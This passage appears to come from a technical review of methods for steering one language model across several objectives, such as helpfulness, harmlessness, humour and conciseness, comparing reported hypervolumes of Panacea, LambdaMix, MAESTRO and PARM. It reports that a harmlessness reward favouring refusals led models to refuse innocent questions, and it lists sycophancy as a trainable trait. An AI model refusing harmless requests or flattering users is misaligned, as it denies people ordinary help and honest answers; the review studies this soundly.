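A random sample of 100 preferences is large enough to estimate average performance over the distribution it comes from, however many tasks there are, but it can't show how the models perform for preferences that the distribution almost never produces. With forty tasks, a better test of control would need only 41 models: one for each corner, where a single task gets all the weight, and one for equal weights. The researchers could then check whether each corner model is more accurate on its own task than the equal-weight model. Testing every equal mixture of two tasks would take another 780 models.

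Chen and Kwok tested LORPMAN's design choices only on UTKFace, which has three tasks. Hypervolume stayed between 0.313 and 0.314 for adapter scales from 0.1 to 1 and fell to 0.310 at a scale of 2. Freezing the main network after only 20 epochs gave 0.305, slightly worse than never freezing it. These effects are small and may differ with forty tasks.

### From labelled tasks to language

Most of these tasks do not conflict in principle. A perfect CelebA network would predict all forty attributes correctly, because getting the smile right doesn't require getting the hat wrong. The CIFAR-100 tasks use different images altogether. The tasks do compete for the limited capacity of the shared layers, but the separate output layers reduce that competition.

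The CityScapes results show that tasks can compete only weakly. Chen and Kwok picked one LORPMAN model and compared it with networks trained for a single task. The LORPMAN model scored higher on labelling (72.13 against 70.96) and had a lower absolute depth error (0.0135 against 0.0141), but its relative depth error was worse. When tasks conflict this little, a method can score well on all of them without offering much choice of trade-offs.

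Style traits compete more directly than labelled tasks do. A chatbot that must decline an invitation in eight words has little room for warmth, and a larger network would not change that. Chatbots also lack the separate output layers that help with labelled tasks.

The fairness problems that Navon and colleagues tested are closer to this, though they have only three objectives. One is accuracy, and the other two limit differences between groups in false positives and false negatives, so all three depend on the same prediction. Given the same preferences, the EPO hypernetwork followed λ about as well as separate EPO models on one of three data sets (0.742 against 0.734) and less well on the other two (0.395 against 0.533, and 0.833 against 0.881).

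The results on training and storage are more likely to carry over to language models. Chen and Kwok trained forty adapters together without the collapse that affected Pareto manifold learning, and a main network that receives the full gradient should help in a language model too. Panacea, however, freezes its main network, so its shared directions would have to provide the same benefit with far fewer parameters.

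## Panacea's tests from two to ten dimensions

Zhong and colleagues say in their abstract that their 2024 Panacea experiments were the first to show that one language model can cover an exponentially large range of preferences. The experiments mainly compared Panacea with a rewarded soup.

| Objectives | Starting model | Tuning | Training data | Preference vectors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1 and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Rewards, preference pairs | BeaverTails | 11 |
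| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Rewards, preference pairs | BeaverTails | 21 |
| 3, 4 or 5 chat traits | Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) | Example answers | 50,000 answers per trait | 21, 56 or 126 |
| 10 chat traits | Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) | Example answers | 50,000 answers per trait | 715 |

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

BeaverTails is a collection of prompts with pairs of answers, and people labelled each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhong and colleagues gave the two base models ordinary instruction tuning before applying Panacea. They avoided publicly released chat models because those had so much safety training that they were hard to steer towards helping with hazardous requests. A developer who adds Panacea to a finished commercial chatbot may therefore get a narrower range of behaviour than these tests suggest.

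The Panacea results in this table use linear scalarisation:

| Objectives | Model | Tuning | Hypervolume, soup | Hypervolume, Panacea | Inner product, soup | Inner product, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1 | Rewards | 517 | 915 | 11.26 | 14.27 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2 | Rewards | 519 | 840 | 8.59 | 14.68 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1 | Pairs | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.639 |
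| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2 | Pairs | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.641 | 0.653 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2 | Rewards | 13,519 | 17,097 | 5.37 | 9.19 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2 | Pairs | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

With reward tuning, Panacea's hypervolume was 77% higher than the soup's on Llama 1 and 62% higher on Llama 2. The raw hypervolumes mean little because Zhong and colleagues multiplied some reward models' outputs by five to match the scale of another. The lead on Llama 2 held across three random seeds, but they ran every other experiment with a single seed because of the cost.

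On Llama 1, Zhong and colleagues also trained 11 separate models, one for each tested preference. Panacea's front was better and smoother than the one these models formed, which they attribute to helpful transfer between the objectives. Transfer may well speed up training, but a fully trained separate model has, by definition, the highest weighted sum its adapter can reach for its own preference. If Panacea did better with an adapter of almost the same size, the separate models were probably not fully trained, so this comparison doesn't show how close Panacea came to the true front.

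On Llama 1, Panacea's training raised both the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards for every λ tested. The harmlessness reward rose even when λ put all the weight on helpfulness. The two objectives therefore conflicted less than is often assumed, and part of Panacea's gain came from improvements that every user would want.

One sample conversation in the Panacea paper gives some idea of how the replies change with λ. Asked about different ways a car can be stolen, the model refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. With a quarter of the weight on helpfulness, it listed several methods, and further increases mostly added detail and advice on prevention. The largest change in this example came in the first quarter of the range, so a user who wanted something between a refusal and a list would need finer control there than elsewhere.

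Panacea's lead nearly disappeared with preference pairs. Zhong and colleagues scored these models by accuracy, the share of labelled pairs on which a model raised the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. The inner product is then the average accuracy, weighted by the user's preferences. On Llama 1, it was 63.9% for Panacea and 63.2% for the soup. With Tchebycheff scalarisation, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.317, slightly below the soup's 0.319, although Zhong and colleagues conclude that Panacea always obtains better fronts with either scalarisation.

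The two kinds of tuning are hard to compare because accuracy has a much narrower range than reward. Random guessing gets 50% of the pairs right, so it would earn a hypervolume of 0.25 with a reference point of zero. A small lead in accuracy could therefore reflect a similar difference between models to a large lead in reward. Accuracy also measures how a model ranks answers somebody else wrote, while the reward scores measure the model's own answers.

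### Adding conciseness

The third objective's reward was a formula based on answer length. An answer of up to 50 tokens earned 4 points. A longer one earned 5 points minus one for every 50 tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens earned 3 points and one of 200 tokens earned 1. In each preference pair, the shorter answer counted as the better one.

Zhong and colleagues report that Panacea's solutions spread evenly over the three-objective front, while most of the soup's clustered in one corner. With reward tuning, Panacea's hypervolume lead was 26%, compared with 62% for the same starting model without the third objective, conciseness. The two hypervolumes have different units and reference points, so the smaller lead is only weak evidence that a third objective made Panacea's task harder. In the later chat tests, the lead grew with the number of objectives.

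Adding objectives is also harder when their rewards have different scales. The helpfulness and harmlessness rewards varied by tens of points, but cutting an answer from 150 tokens to 50 raised the conciseness reward by only two points. In a weighted sum, a weight of 0.5 on conciseness therefore has much less influence than the same weight on harmlessness. A developer with thirty reward models would have to put them all on comparable scales before equal weights meant equal importance.

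### Ablations on two objectives

Zhong and colleagues tested their design choices on helpfulness and harmlessness. They replaced the trainable scale with fixed values from 1 down to 0.00001, and every fixed value gave a significantly worse Pareto front.

Zhong and colleagues also restricted Panacea to parts of the network. Adapting only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers or only the first ten layers worked about as well as the other choices, but adapting only the last ten was worse. A 7-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers, so adapting less than a third of them was enough for two objectives. This suggests the full adapter has spare capacity for more objectives, although they did not repeat the test with ten.

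The model improved quickly on harmlessness but more slowly on helpfulness, and the front widened only gradually in both directions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that sampling preferences according to how quickly each objective is improving could speed up training. That would matter more with dozens of objectives, because a fixed training budget could run out before the model has fully learned the slowest ones.

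Another test used preference weights outside the simplex, on a model for humour, helpfulness and conciseness. Zhong and colleagues multiplied Panacea's weights, λ, by eight and the soup's by two. Their soup averages the three factors of each adapter separately, so doubling the weights makes its whole update eight times larger. Panacea's answers still matched λ, while the soup's became unreadable. But the comparison favours Panacea, because multiplying λ by eight leaves its eight shared directions unchanged. Its answers may have stayed readable simply because the part of the update that λ controls is small.

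### Ten chat traits from one prompted model

The ten traits were humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. The three-trait test used humorous, philosophical and helpful. The four-trait test added sycophantic, and the five-trait test also added concise. The ten did not include honesty, which often conflicts with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them.

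Zhong and colleagues generated examples of these traits with Llama 3 Instruct rather than collecting them from people. They asked the model to answer general instructions, with an extra line telling it to respond in a humorous way, a formal way and so on. They then trained Panacea on the answers, starting from the same Llama 3 Instruct model. Panacea therefore had to reproduce, through λ, styles that its starting model could already produce from a one-line prompt, which is easier than teaching a model a quality it lacks.

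The scores also differed from those in the two-objective reward tests. For each λ, Zhong and colleagues measured the model's loss on held-out answers for every trait. A lower loss means the model gives those answers a higher probability. They did not use reward models or human judges to check whether the model's own answers were humorous or formal. They chose this kind of tuning because it is easier to train and scales better, so the ten-objective result does not directly test tuning with ten rewards.

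### How large is the lead at ten traits?

Zhong and colleagues describe Panacea as an order of magnitude better than the soup on ten traits, with no sign of a plateau. The hypervolumes do differ by a factor of about twelve, but a constant advantage on each axis produces a larger ratio as m grows. The m-th root corrects for this, as it did with twenty and forty image tasks. Here it gives the side of a cube with the same volume as the region that the front dominates:

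| Traits | Hypervolume, Panacea | Hypervolume, soup | Ratio | m-th root, Panacea | m-th root, soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.7 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The last three columns are rough arithmetic on the published hypervolumes, not results that Zhong and colleagues report. The gap between the roots grows from 0.13 to 0.18 as the number of traits goes from three to ten. If the relative lead per trait had stayed at its three-trait level, the hypervolume ratio at ten traits would still have risen to about six. Most of the widening therefore comes from the way hypervolume compounds the lead across traits. From five traits to ten, the lead per trait even shrinks slightly.

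Rounding makes the ten-trait ratio very uncertain. The soup's published value of 0.01 could be from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true ratio could be from about 8 to 25. Rounding affects the tenth roots less, and the soup's would lie between 0.59 and 0.66.

The ratio also depends on the reference point. Zhong and colleagues require only that every solution dominates it, and they don't give its value. If each front is treated as a single cube, lowering the reference point by 0.5 on each of the ten traits would lengthen the sides to 1.31 and 1.13 and reduce the ratio from twelve to about four, without any change in the models.

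The inner product adds weighted scores instead of multiplying them. For three, four, five and ten traits, Panacea scored −0.42, −0.43, −0.42 and −0.47, and the soup scored −0.58, −0.65, −0.66 and −0.66. Panacea's lead was thus 0.16, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.19. These values are too close to zero to be log-probabilities of whole answers, so they are presumably averages per token. If so, Panacea gave a typical token of the ten-trait test answers a probability of about 0.63, compared with 0.52 for the soup. This improvement is useful but far less than tenfold, and the lead shrank between five and ten traits.

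Some of Panacea's lead may also come from averaging the soup's adapter factors separately, which distorts mixtures of traits but not corners, where one trait has all the weight. With equal weights on four traits, each expert's own update enters at 1/64 of its strength instead of a quarter. Corners made up 14% of the preferences in the three-trait test and 1.4% in the ten-trait test, so the distortion affects a larger share of the results as traits are added. It would be milder if the experts started from the same random factors and stayed close to them. The soup's averaged adapter also has a rank of 9, half of Panacea's 18 in the ten-trait test, although averaging the experts' full weight updates could give a rank of up to 90.

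Panacea's own results are better evidence about scaling than its lead over this soup. The root of its hypervolume stayed near 0.8, and its inner product fell by only 0.05 between five traits and ten. The comparison is rough because the trait sets differ, but the results show no collapse at ten.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the fronts were convex, as their theorem predicts. For the tests with more than three traits, they computed each front's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all its points, and found that every tested point lay on the hull's boundary. This check doesn't distinguish a front that bulges outwards from one that bends inwards. For example, the invented models Terse, Even and Warm, with scores of (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10), form a triangle, so all three lie on the boundary of their convex hull even though their front bends inwards.

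### The tests mixed at most four of the ten traits

In the ten-trait test, the steps of 0.25 limited every preference to at most four traits:

| Traits | Preferences tested | With only one trait | With every trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 56 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 126 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 715 | 10 | 0 |

Of the 715 preferences, 10 used one trait, 135 used two, 360 used three and 210 used four. The results therefore show that Panacea can handle many combinations of up to four traits, but they provide no evidence about a user who wants a little of all ten. In the five-trait test, only one preference used every trait, with a weight of 0.2 on each.

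A user who weights all ten dimensions equally is also harder to serve, because equal weights shrink the part of Panacea's update that depends on λ. If the directions are orthogonal, that part falls to 32% of its full size, compared with at least 50% on the tested grid.

However, the grid was not an easy test for Panacea. Zhong and colleagues do not say how many extra draws they took at the corners, but almost every other training draw gave all ten traits some weight. The tested mixtures of two, three or four traits were therefore unlike most of those in training, but the model handled them without an obvious drop in performance. Zhong and colleagues did not test equal weights on all ten traits, which would have taken just one more evaluation.

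### A model could score well without following λ

The loss on example answers barely penalises a model that ignores the user's preferences. Suppose a model picks one of the ten traits at random at the start of each reply, then writes as well as a specialist in that trait. It picks humour one time in ten, so its log-probability for a whole humorous test answer is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, below the humour specialist's. Over a 200-token answer, that is about 0.01 per token, far less than Panacea's lead of 0.19 over the soup.

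The loss penalty is so small because the model predicts each word of a test answer from the words before it. Once an answer has opened with a joke, the model can infer the style and predict the rest accurately. But a user who puts all the weight on humour would get a humorous reply only one time in ten. In principle, a single fixed model of this kind could come close to the best possible loss on all ten traits at once, and so reach a very high hypervolume.

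Zhong and colleagues did not compare Panacea with an ordinary adapter trained on all ten collections together, with no preference vector. If that adapter matched Panacea's hypervolume, the ten-trait score would mostly measure how well an adapter had learned the ten styles. A much lower hypervolume would be stronger evidence that λ contributed to Panacea's score. They also report no ten-trait test of whether each trait's loss falls as its own weight rises.

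Their sample conversations do show λ changing the replies. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 10, the three-trait model reflected on the nature of sums with all the weight on philosophy, and answered directly with all the weight on helpfulness. With the weight split equally between humour and helpfulness, it made jokes while working through the calculation and still reached 55. A user would probably prefer this combination of both traits in one reply to getting one of them at random. But Zhong and colleagues selected these examples, and none comes from the ten-trait model.

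The tests also have no prompted baseline. The prompted Llama 3 Instruct wrote the training and test answers, so if these were sampled without altering its probabilities, no model could have a lower expected loss on a single trait's answers. At the corners of the simplex, Panacea could then at best match the one-line prompt. It might do better on mixtures of traits, because a number gives finer control than a phrase such as "slightly humorous and very formal". A comparison with prompts that name several traits would have tested this directly, with no extra training.

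### Training time and finding λ

Training on a server with eight GPUs took 3 hours 35 minutes for three traits and 11 hours 8 minutes for ten. The time per trait was nearly constant, at 67 to 72 minutes, because each trait added 50,000 answers. At that rate, thirty traits would take about 33 hours. If the program drew one preference vector per batch, it drew roughly 3,100 in the ten-trait run, about twice as many as in the three-trait run. So the number of draws grew far more slowly than the number of points on any evenly spaced grid.

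Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can find the true Pareto-optimal language models to compare with, and that it is unclear how to find the preference vector λ that suits a particular user. They suggest letting users try several, since changing λ takes almost no computation. A patient user could try all 11 settings for two objectives, but even the coarse grid for ten objectives has 715.

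## Controlled comparisons on two and three objectives

Zhong and colleagues trained both Panacea and the soup it beat, so their comparison depends on how well one group tuned each method. Three other groups have since trained Panacea's adapter alongside their own methods, each using the same prompts and scorers for every method it compared. Karouzos and Aletras tested two objectives at a time, while Lee and colleagues and Lin and colleagues tested up to three. These tests fall far short of dozens of objectives, but if a method's output doesn't respond to λ with two objectives, it is unlikely to with thirty.

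### How LambdaMix trains its adapters

LambdaMix keeps one rank-8 adapter per objective and mixes them in the proportions given by λ. Karouzos and Aletras train the adapters with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. One update has six steps:

1. The program picks λ and mixes the adapters accordingly.
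2. The mixed model writes eight answers to each of eight prompts.
3. Reward models or automatic checks score every answer on every objective.
4. For each prompt and objective, the program subtracts the mean of the eight scores and divides by their standard deviation.
5. It adds up the standardised scores, using λ as the weights, and standardises the totals over the whole batch.
6. It makes answers with positive totals more likely and answers with negative totals less likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

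The fourth step, reward normalisation, stops an objective with large raw scores from dominating the others. But it makes an objective's influence depend on how much the answers' scores on it vary. If seven of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, the wrong one gets a normalised accuracy reward of −2.47. If only four are correct, each wrong one gets −0.94. If all eight are correct, accuracy has no effect on the update.

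Normalisation raised hypervolume on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, two of four for maths with formatting rules, and neither of the two tested on rewriting. It also can't stop each objective's influence on the total score from shrinking as more objectives are added. If the standardised scores are independent and equally weighted, each one's correlation with the total is 0.71 for two objectives but 0.18 for thirty, so the funniest of eight answers could easily become less likely because of its other 29 scores.

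### Results on four models

The three tasks each had two objectives:

| Task | Objectives | Scoring | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering risky questions | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Two learned reward models | 1,354 |
| Maths with formatting rules, such as "no commas" | Accuracy, compliance | Automatic checks | 300 |
| Rewriting online comments | Keeping the wording, hiding personal details | Word overlap, a language-model judge | 111 |

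Karouzos and Aletras re-implemented four other methods that feed λ to a single model, and trained them with group-relative methods too. One was Panacea. Prompt conditioning writes the weights into the prompt and trains one ordinary adapter. MOC adds a constraint that ties each objective's reward to its weight, and PRISM combines the predictions of several branches that share an adapter. They also tested HoE, which routes between separately trained adapters. These are the hypervolumes for helpfulness and harmlessness:

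| Model | Untrained | Panacea | MOC | PRISM | Prompt conditioning | HoE | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3669 | 0.3733 | 0.3531 | 0.3428 | 0.4402 | 0.7844 | 0.7625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6204 | 0.6328 | 0.5272 | 0.5923 | 0.7466 | 0.7580 | 0.7913 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6850 | 0.6906 | 0.7102 | 0.6958 | 0.7760 | 0.7602 | 0.8735 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.6972 | 0.7070 | 0.7066 | 0.7117 | 0.7962 | 0.7657 | 0.8547 |

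LambdaMix came first on the three Qwen models, and HoE came first on Olmo. The pattern was the same on the maths task, where LambdaMix reached 0.8099 on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.5217 for prompt conditioning and 0.4833 for Panacea.

The methods differed even more in how far λ moved the scores. On Qwen3.5-9B, the results for helpfulness and harmlessness were:

| Method | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals, helpfulness | Reversals, harmlessness |
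|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt conditioning | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3 | 2 |
| MOC | 0.190 | 0.152 | 6 | 4 |
| Panacea | 0.156 | 0.121 | 5 | 5 |
| PRISM | 0.086 | 0.083 | 7 | 5 |

There are ten steps between neighbouring preferences among the eleven tested. If a model ignored λ and its scores varied only by chance, about five of those steps would be reversals. Panacea, MOC and PRISM therefore gave users almost no control in this test.

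LambdaMix's control was clearest with Qwen3.6-27B on maths problems. As the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47% to 95% and compliance with the formatting rules fell from 98% to 75%, and neither trend reversed. Single answers followed the weights less consistently. When Karouzos and Aletras asked the 9-billion-parameter model about manipulative marketing, its harmlessness score was 10.6 with a helpfulness weight of 0, 5.8 with a weight of 0.5 and 7.8 with a weight of 1.

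LambdaMix and prompt conditioning each trained on 32,000 answers, but LambdaMix stored 13.2 million adapter parameters and prompt conditioning stored 6.6 million. The results have no error bars, and small differences on the smaller test sets mean little. On the rewriting task with Qwen3.5-9B, for example, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 0.3947 and LambdaMix with normalisation reached 0.3858, a gap equivalent to roughly one comment out of 111.

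### Why λ has to set both the mixture and the reward weights

LambdaMix uses λ both to mix the adapters that generate the answers and to weight the rewards used to score them. Karouzos and Aletras trained controls on Qwen3.5-9B in which the adapter weights, the reward weights, or both stayed at (0.5, 0.5), then tested every version at the same eleven mixtures.

| What λ changed during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
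|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

When only the mixture varies, every mixture is trained on the same equal-weight objective, so nothing in training makes the two adapters differ. When only the reward weights vary, both adapters are always active at half strength, so they receive the same training signal through the layer and nothing ties the first adapter to helpfulness. When both vary, an update at λ = (1, 0) uses only the helpfulness adapter and counts only the helpfulness reward, so each adapter learns its own objective. Intermediate preferences train the adapters to work together.

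The maths task gave the same result. The accuracy span fell from 0.287 to 0.050 when only the mixture varied and to 0.017 when only the reward weights did.

These controls show that λ must link the adapters to the rewards. They don't show that training adapters together is better than training them separately, because all four versions trained their adapters together. The comparison with a soup, which averages two separately trained adapters, is more relevant to that question. The soup had a hypervolume of 0.7426 and a helpfulness span of 0.510, both well below LambdaMix's.

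However, much of LambdaMix's lead over specialist adapters comes from something other than adjusting to λ. Karouzos and Aletras also trained five single-adapter specialists with the same normalised rewards, each for one fixed λ. The equal-weight specialist had the same training goal as the control in which λ changed nothing. Its two scores correspond to a hypervolume of 0.726, far below the control's 0.820, and all five specialists together reached 0.741. The control's lead over the five specialists was therefore about 60% of LambdaMix's, even though the control had no training on different preferences.

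The adapters' starting values may explain this. In LambdaMix, the numbers in A start between −0.354 and 0.354. In PEFT, the software library that Karouzos and Aletras used, the default range for a layer with 4,096 inputs is about −0.016 to 0.016. Since B starts at zero, the size of A determines how much an early update changes the layer. At the same learning rate, a specialist with the default values would change over twenty times more slowly. The paper doesn't give the specialists' starting values, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, it also applies to the soups and HoE, which reuse specialist adapters.

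The Olmo results also contain a discrepancy. The soup had no reversals on helpfulness, so its span of 2.95 must be the difference between its two endpoints. Those endpoints are single-objective specialists, but the published span for all five specialists is only 0.53. HoE builds on the same two endpoint adapters, so its win on Olmo needs a second run to confirm it.

### MAESTRO: a written preference and an adversary

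Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, gives λ to the model in words. For λ = (0.8, 0.2), the input starts with "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A short description of each objective follows, with an instruction to favour the one with the higher weight when they conflict. MAESTRO trains one ordinary adapter to follow these prompts. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, with a separate estimate of expected reward for each objective.

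Unlike Panacea, MAESTRO changes which preferences it trains on as it goes. It draws λ from a Dirichlet distribution with one adjustable number αᵢ per objective, and all of these start at 1, which gives uniform draws. A large αᵢ makes preferences that favour objective i more common. Before each update of the model, an "adversary" adjusts the distribution:

1. The program draws eight preferences, and the model answers one prompt for each.
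2. The program turns each reward into a smoothed rank within these eight answers, so that the objectives' different scales don't matter, and combines the ranks using each answer's own λ.
3. It changes the αᵢ so that preferences like those with below-average totals become more likely.
4. It draws 64 new preferences from the adjusted distribution, one per prompt, and uses the resulting answers to train the model.

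For example, suppose both αᵢ are 1 and one of the eight answers in a batch, written for λ = (0.8, 0.2), scores 0.2 below the average. This answer alone would raise the first αᵢ to about 1.002 and lower the second to about 0.998, so future draws would lean slightly more towards the first objective.

The tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and five random seeds. In this table, "worst score" is the weighted score at whichever tested preference a method served worst:

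| Method | Harmless–helpful, hypervolume | Harmless–helpful, worst score | Humour–helpful, hypervolume | Humour–helpful, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 0.760 | 8.867 | 1.084 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 0.407 | 6.976 | 0.665 |
| Rewarded soup | 8.790 | 0.293 | 5.540 | 0.349 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.315 | 4.464 | 0.196 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.024 | 4.547 | −0.049 |

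Bone Soups averages experts that were each trained on a mixture of rewards. Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt and trains the model on example answers. MAESTRO beat both by far more than the variation between seeds, and it trained in 8.95 GPU hours, less than half the time of any other method in the study. On summarisation, though, it effectively tied with Bone Soups, scoring 1.478 against 1.470.

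Lee and colleagues tested 13 preferences with all three objectives (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour). MAESTRO covered a wider region than the two soups and Rewards-in-Context. They show this in a plot but report no hypervolumes.

They also re-scored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context collapsed. The new scores also showed that the harmlessness reward model used in training favoured refusals. As a result, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt.

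A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could also follow prompts about humour and helpfulness. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's on the same prompts. This suggests that preferences written in the prompt can extend to new objectives without retraining, whereas a method with one adapter per objective would have to train a new adapter. But the two pairs share helpfulness, so each transfer involved only one new objective, and the prompt described it.

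One model for many preferences also needs a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model ignores λ and preferences are sampled symmetrically, each of the m rewards has an average weight of 1/m, while the penalty keeps its full strength. Lee and colleagues show that the penalty coefficient should then be m times smaller to match a model trained on one objective. Dividing it by m improved the fronts in their experiments, although they also allowed the model a larger total drift. For thirty objectives, their usual coefficient of 0.2 would become 0.0067. A coefficient copied from single-objective training could hold the model back from learning any of the objectives.

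### Two answers to which preferences to train on

PaLoRA's schedule needs no feedback from the model. Dimitriadis and colleagues move from the centre of the simplex to its edges so that the network learns what all tasks share before the adapters specialise. LambdaMix uses a version with four fixed vectors, a = (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random draw, and cycles through them. At update s of S, the training preference is

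λᵢ is proportional to (aᵢ + 10⁻⁸)^(s/0.3S)

At the first update the exponent is zero, so every vector gives (0.5, 0.5). The exponent reaches 1 after 30% of training, when λ equals a, and rises to 3.3 by the end, which exaggerates any imbalance in a. For example, a vector of (0.6, 0.4) ends with weights near (0.79, 0.21). The weights for the corner vectors change much faster, with about 98% already on one objective after 30 of the 500 updates.

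About half of LambdaMix's updates therefore train a model for a single objective, and a quarter train one for equal weights. Only the random vector covers preferences in between, and only on one side of the centre. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B had just one reversal across eleven preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness, and ten of the eleven were non-dominated. A jointly trained mixture can thus fill in most trade-offs between two objectives without dense sampling.

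This is encouraging for larger m. With thirty objectives, the same recipe would need 32 vectors: thirty corners, the centre and a random vector. Giving each vector as many updates as in LambdaMix would take 4,000 updates instead of 500, so the number of updates would grow roughly linearly with m. Nobody has tested whether those 32 vectors would be enough to cover mixtures of five or ten qualities.

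MAESTRO's adversary tends to move in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues observed that weighted scores were much higher at the corners than near the centre, so the adversary concentrated on interior preferences. But a low score there doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs more training. Suppose a system always returned the best of the five invented assistants for the user's λ. Its weighted score would be 10 when only brevity counts, 9 when only warmth counts and 7 at equal weights. An adversary that selects preferences with low scores would keep training the system near the centre, even though it could not improve there. The adversary would instead need to measure the gap between the system's score and the best achievable score, which requires a separately trained model for each preference.

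With two objectives, this did no visible harm. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed Dirichlet distributions that Lee and colleagues tried on both the harmless–helpful and humour–helpful pairs, while none of the fixed distributions worked well on both. With thirty objectives it could matter more, because uniform draws already cluster near the centre and users with one dominant preference would get even less training. The adversary would also have to adjust thirty numbers from eight answers at a time, so its estimates would be noisy.

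No published experiment trains the same model with PaLoRA's schedule and with the adversary. Karouzos and Aletras kept the schedule in all their controls, so it is unknown how much of LambdaMix's success comes from the schedule.

### PARM on two and three objectives

PARM steers a frozen main model with a second model that depends on λ. Lin and colleagues compared it with GenARM, which also steers a frozen model but trains a separate guiding model for each objective and adds up their outputs, weighted by λ. They also tested a rewarded soup and multi-objective decoding (MOD), which mixes the predictions of separately tuned models.

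| Objectives | Main model | Soup | MOD | GenARM | PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 7 billion parameters | 69.79 | 89.96 | 99.34 | 113.38 |
| Helpful, harmless | 65 billion | not tested | 96.57 | 114.76 | 121.73 |
| Helpful, harmless, humorous | 7 billion | not tested | 42.92 | 44.38 | 82.12 |

PARM's hypervolume was 14% higher than GenARM's on two objectives with the 7-billion-parameter main model, and 85% higher on three objectives. Corrected for the extra dimension, the lead per objective rose from about 7% to 23%, which is weak evidence for joint training as objectives are added. However, the third objective may not be the cause, because the two tests used different data and guiding models. The guiding models had 7 billion parameters in the two-objective test and 1.1 billion in the three-objective test.

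Of the 36 preferences in the three-objective test, 30 gave no weight to at least one objective, so most of the evidence is still about pairs of objectives. PARM's advantages in speed and size are clearer. It took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, compared with 48 for GenARM, and its adapter had a third as many parameters. Both advantages should grow with the number of objectives, because GenARM runs a separate guiding model for each one.

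### Panacea in other groups' hands

All three groups tested Panacea's adapter against a soup. The LambdaMix rows in this table are for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Study | Objectives | Panacea | Soup | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Harmless, helpful | 7.717 | 8.790 | 10.590 |
| Lee and colleagues | Humorous, helpful | 4.464 | 5.540 | 8.867 |
| Lee and colleagues | Good summary, faithful | 0.790 | 0.923 | 1.478 |
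| Karouzos and Aletras | Helpful, harmless | 0.6906 | 0.7426 | 0.8735 |
| Karouzos and Aletras | Accurate, compliant | 0.4833 | 0.6853 | 0.8099 |
| Karouzos and Aletras | Same wording, private | 0.3947 | 0.4193 | 0.3858 |
| Lin and colleagues | Helpful, harmless | 101.81 | 69.79 | 113.38 |

Panacea did worse than the soup in six of seven comparisons. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, usually found Panacea well ahead, perhaps partly because they averaged the factors of the soup's adapters separately. The one comparison that Panacea won wasn't a fair one, because the two methods adapted different models. Lin and colleagues put Panacea's adapter in the guiding model but built the soup from tuned copies of the main model.

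Re-implementations can also make a method look worse than it is, since researchers tend to spend more time on their own methods. To reduce this risk, Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and chose among them using separate validation data. Karouzos and Aletras don't describe a similar search.

Their shared settings were probably a poor fit for Panacea. The optimiser moves each trainable number by at most roughly the learning rate at each update. With a peak rate of 0.000001 that falls to zero over 500 updates, no number can move by much more than 0.00025. Panacea's strengths start at zero, and its direction vectors start with entries of about 0.02. In a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the largest change Panacea could learn would therefore be several hundred times smaller than LambdaMix's, even if both multiply their changes by 16 as LambdaMix does. This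 rough estimate assumes that Panacea used the default learning rate. It fits the result on Qwen3.5-9B, where Panacea's hypervolume was 0.6906 and the untrained model's was 0.6850. We can't judge Panacea's design from a model that has hardly changed, so Lee and colleagues provide the better evidence against it.

### Is a written preference enough?

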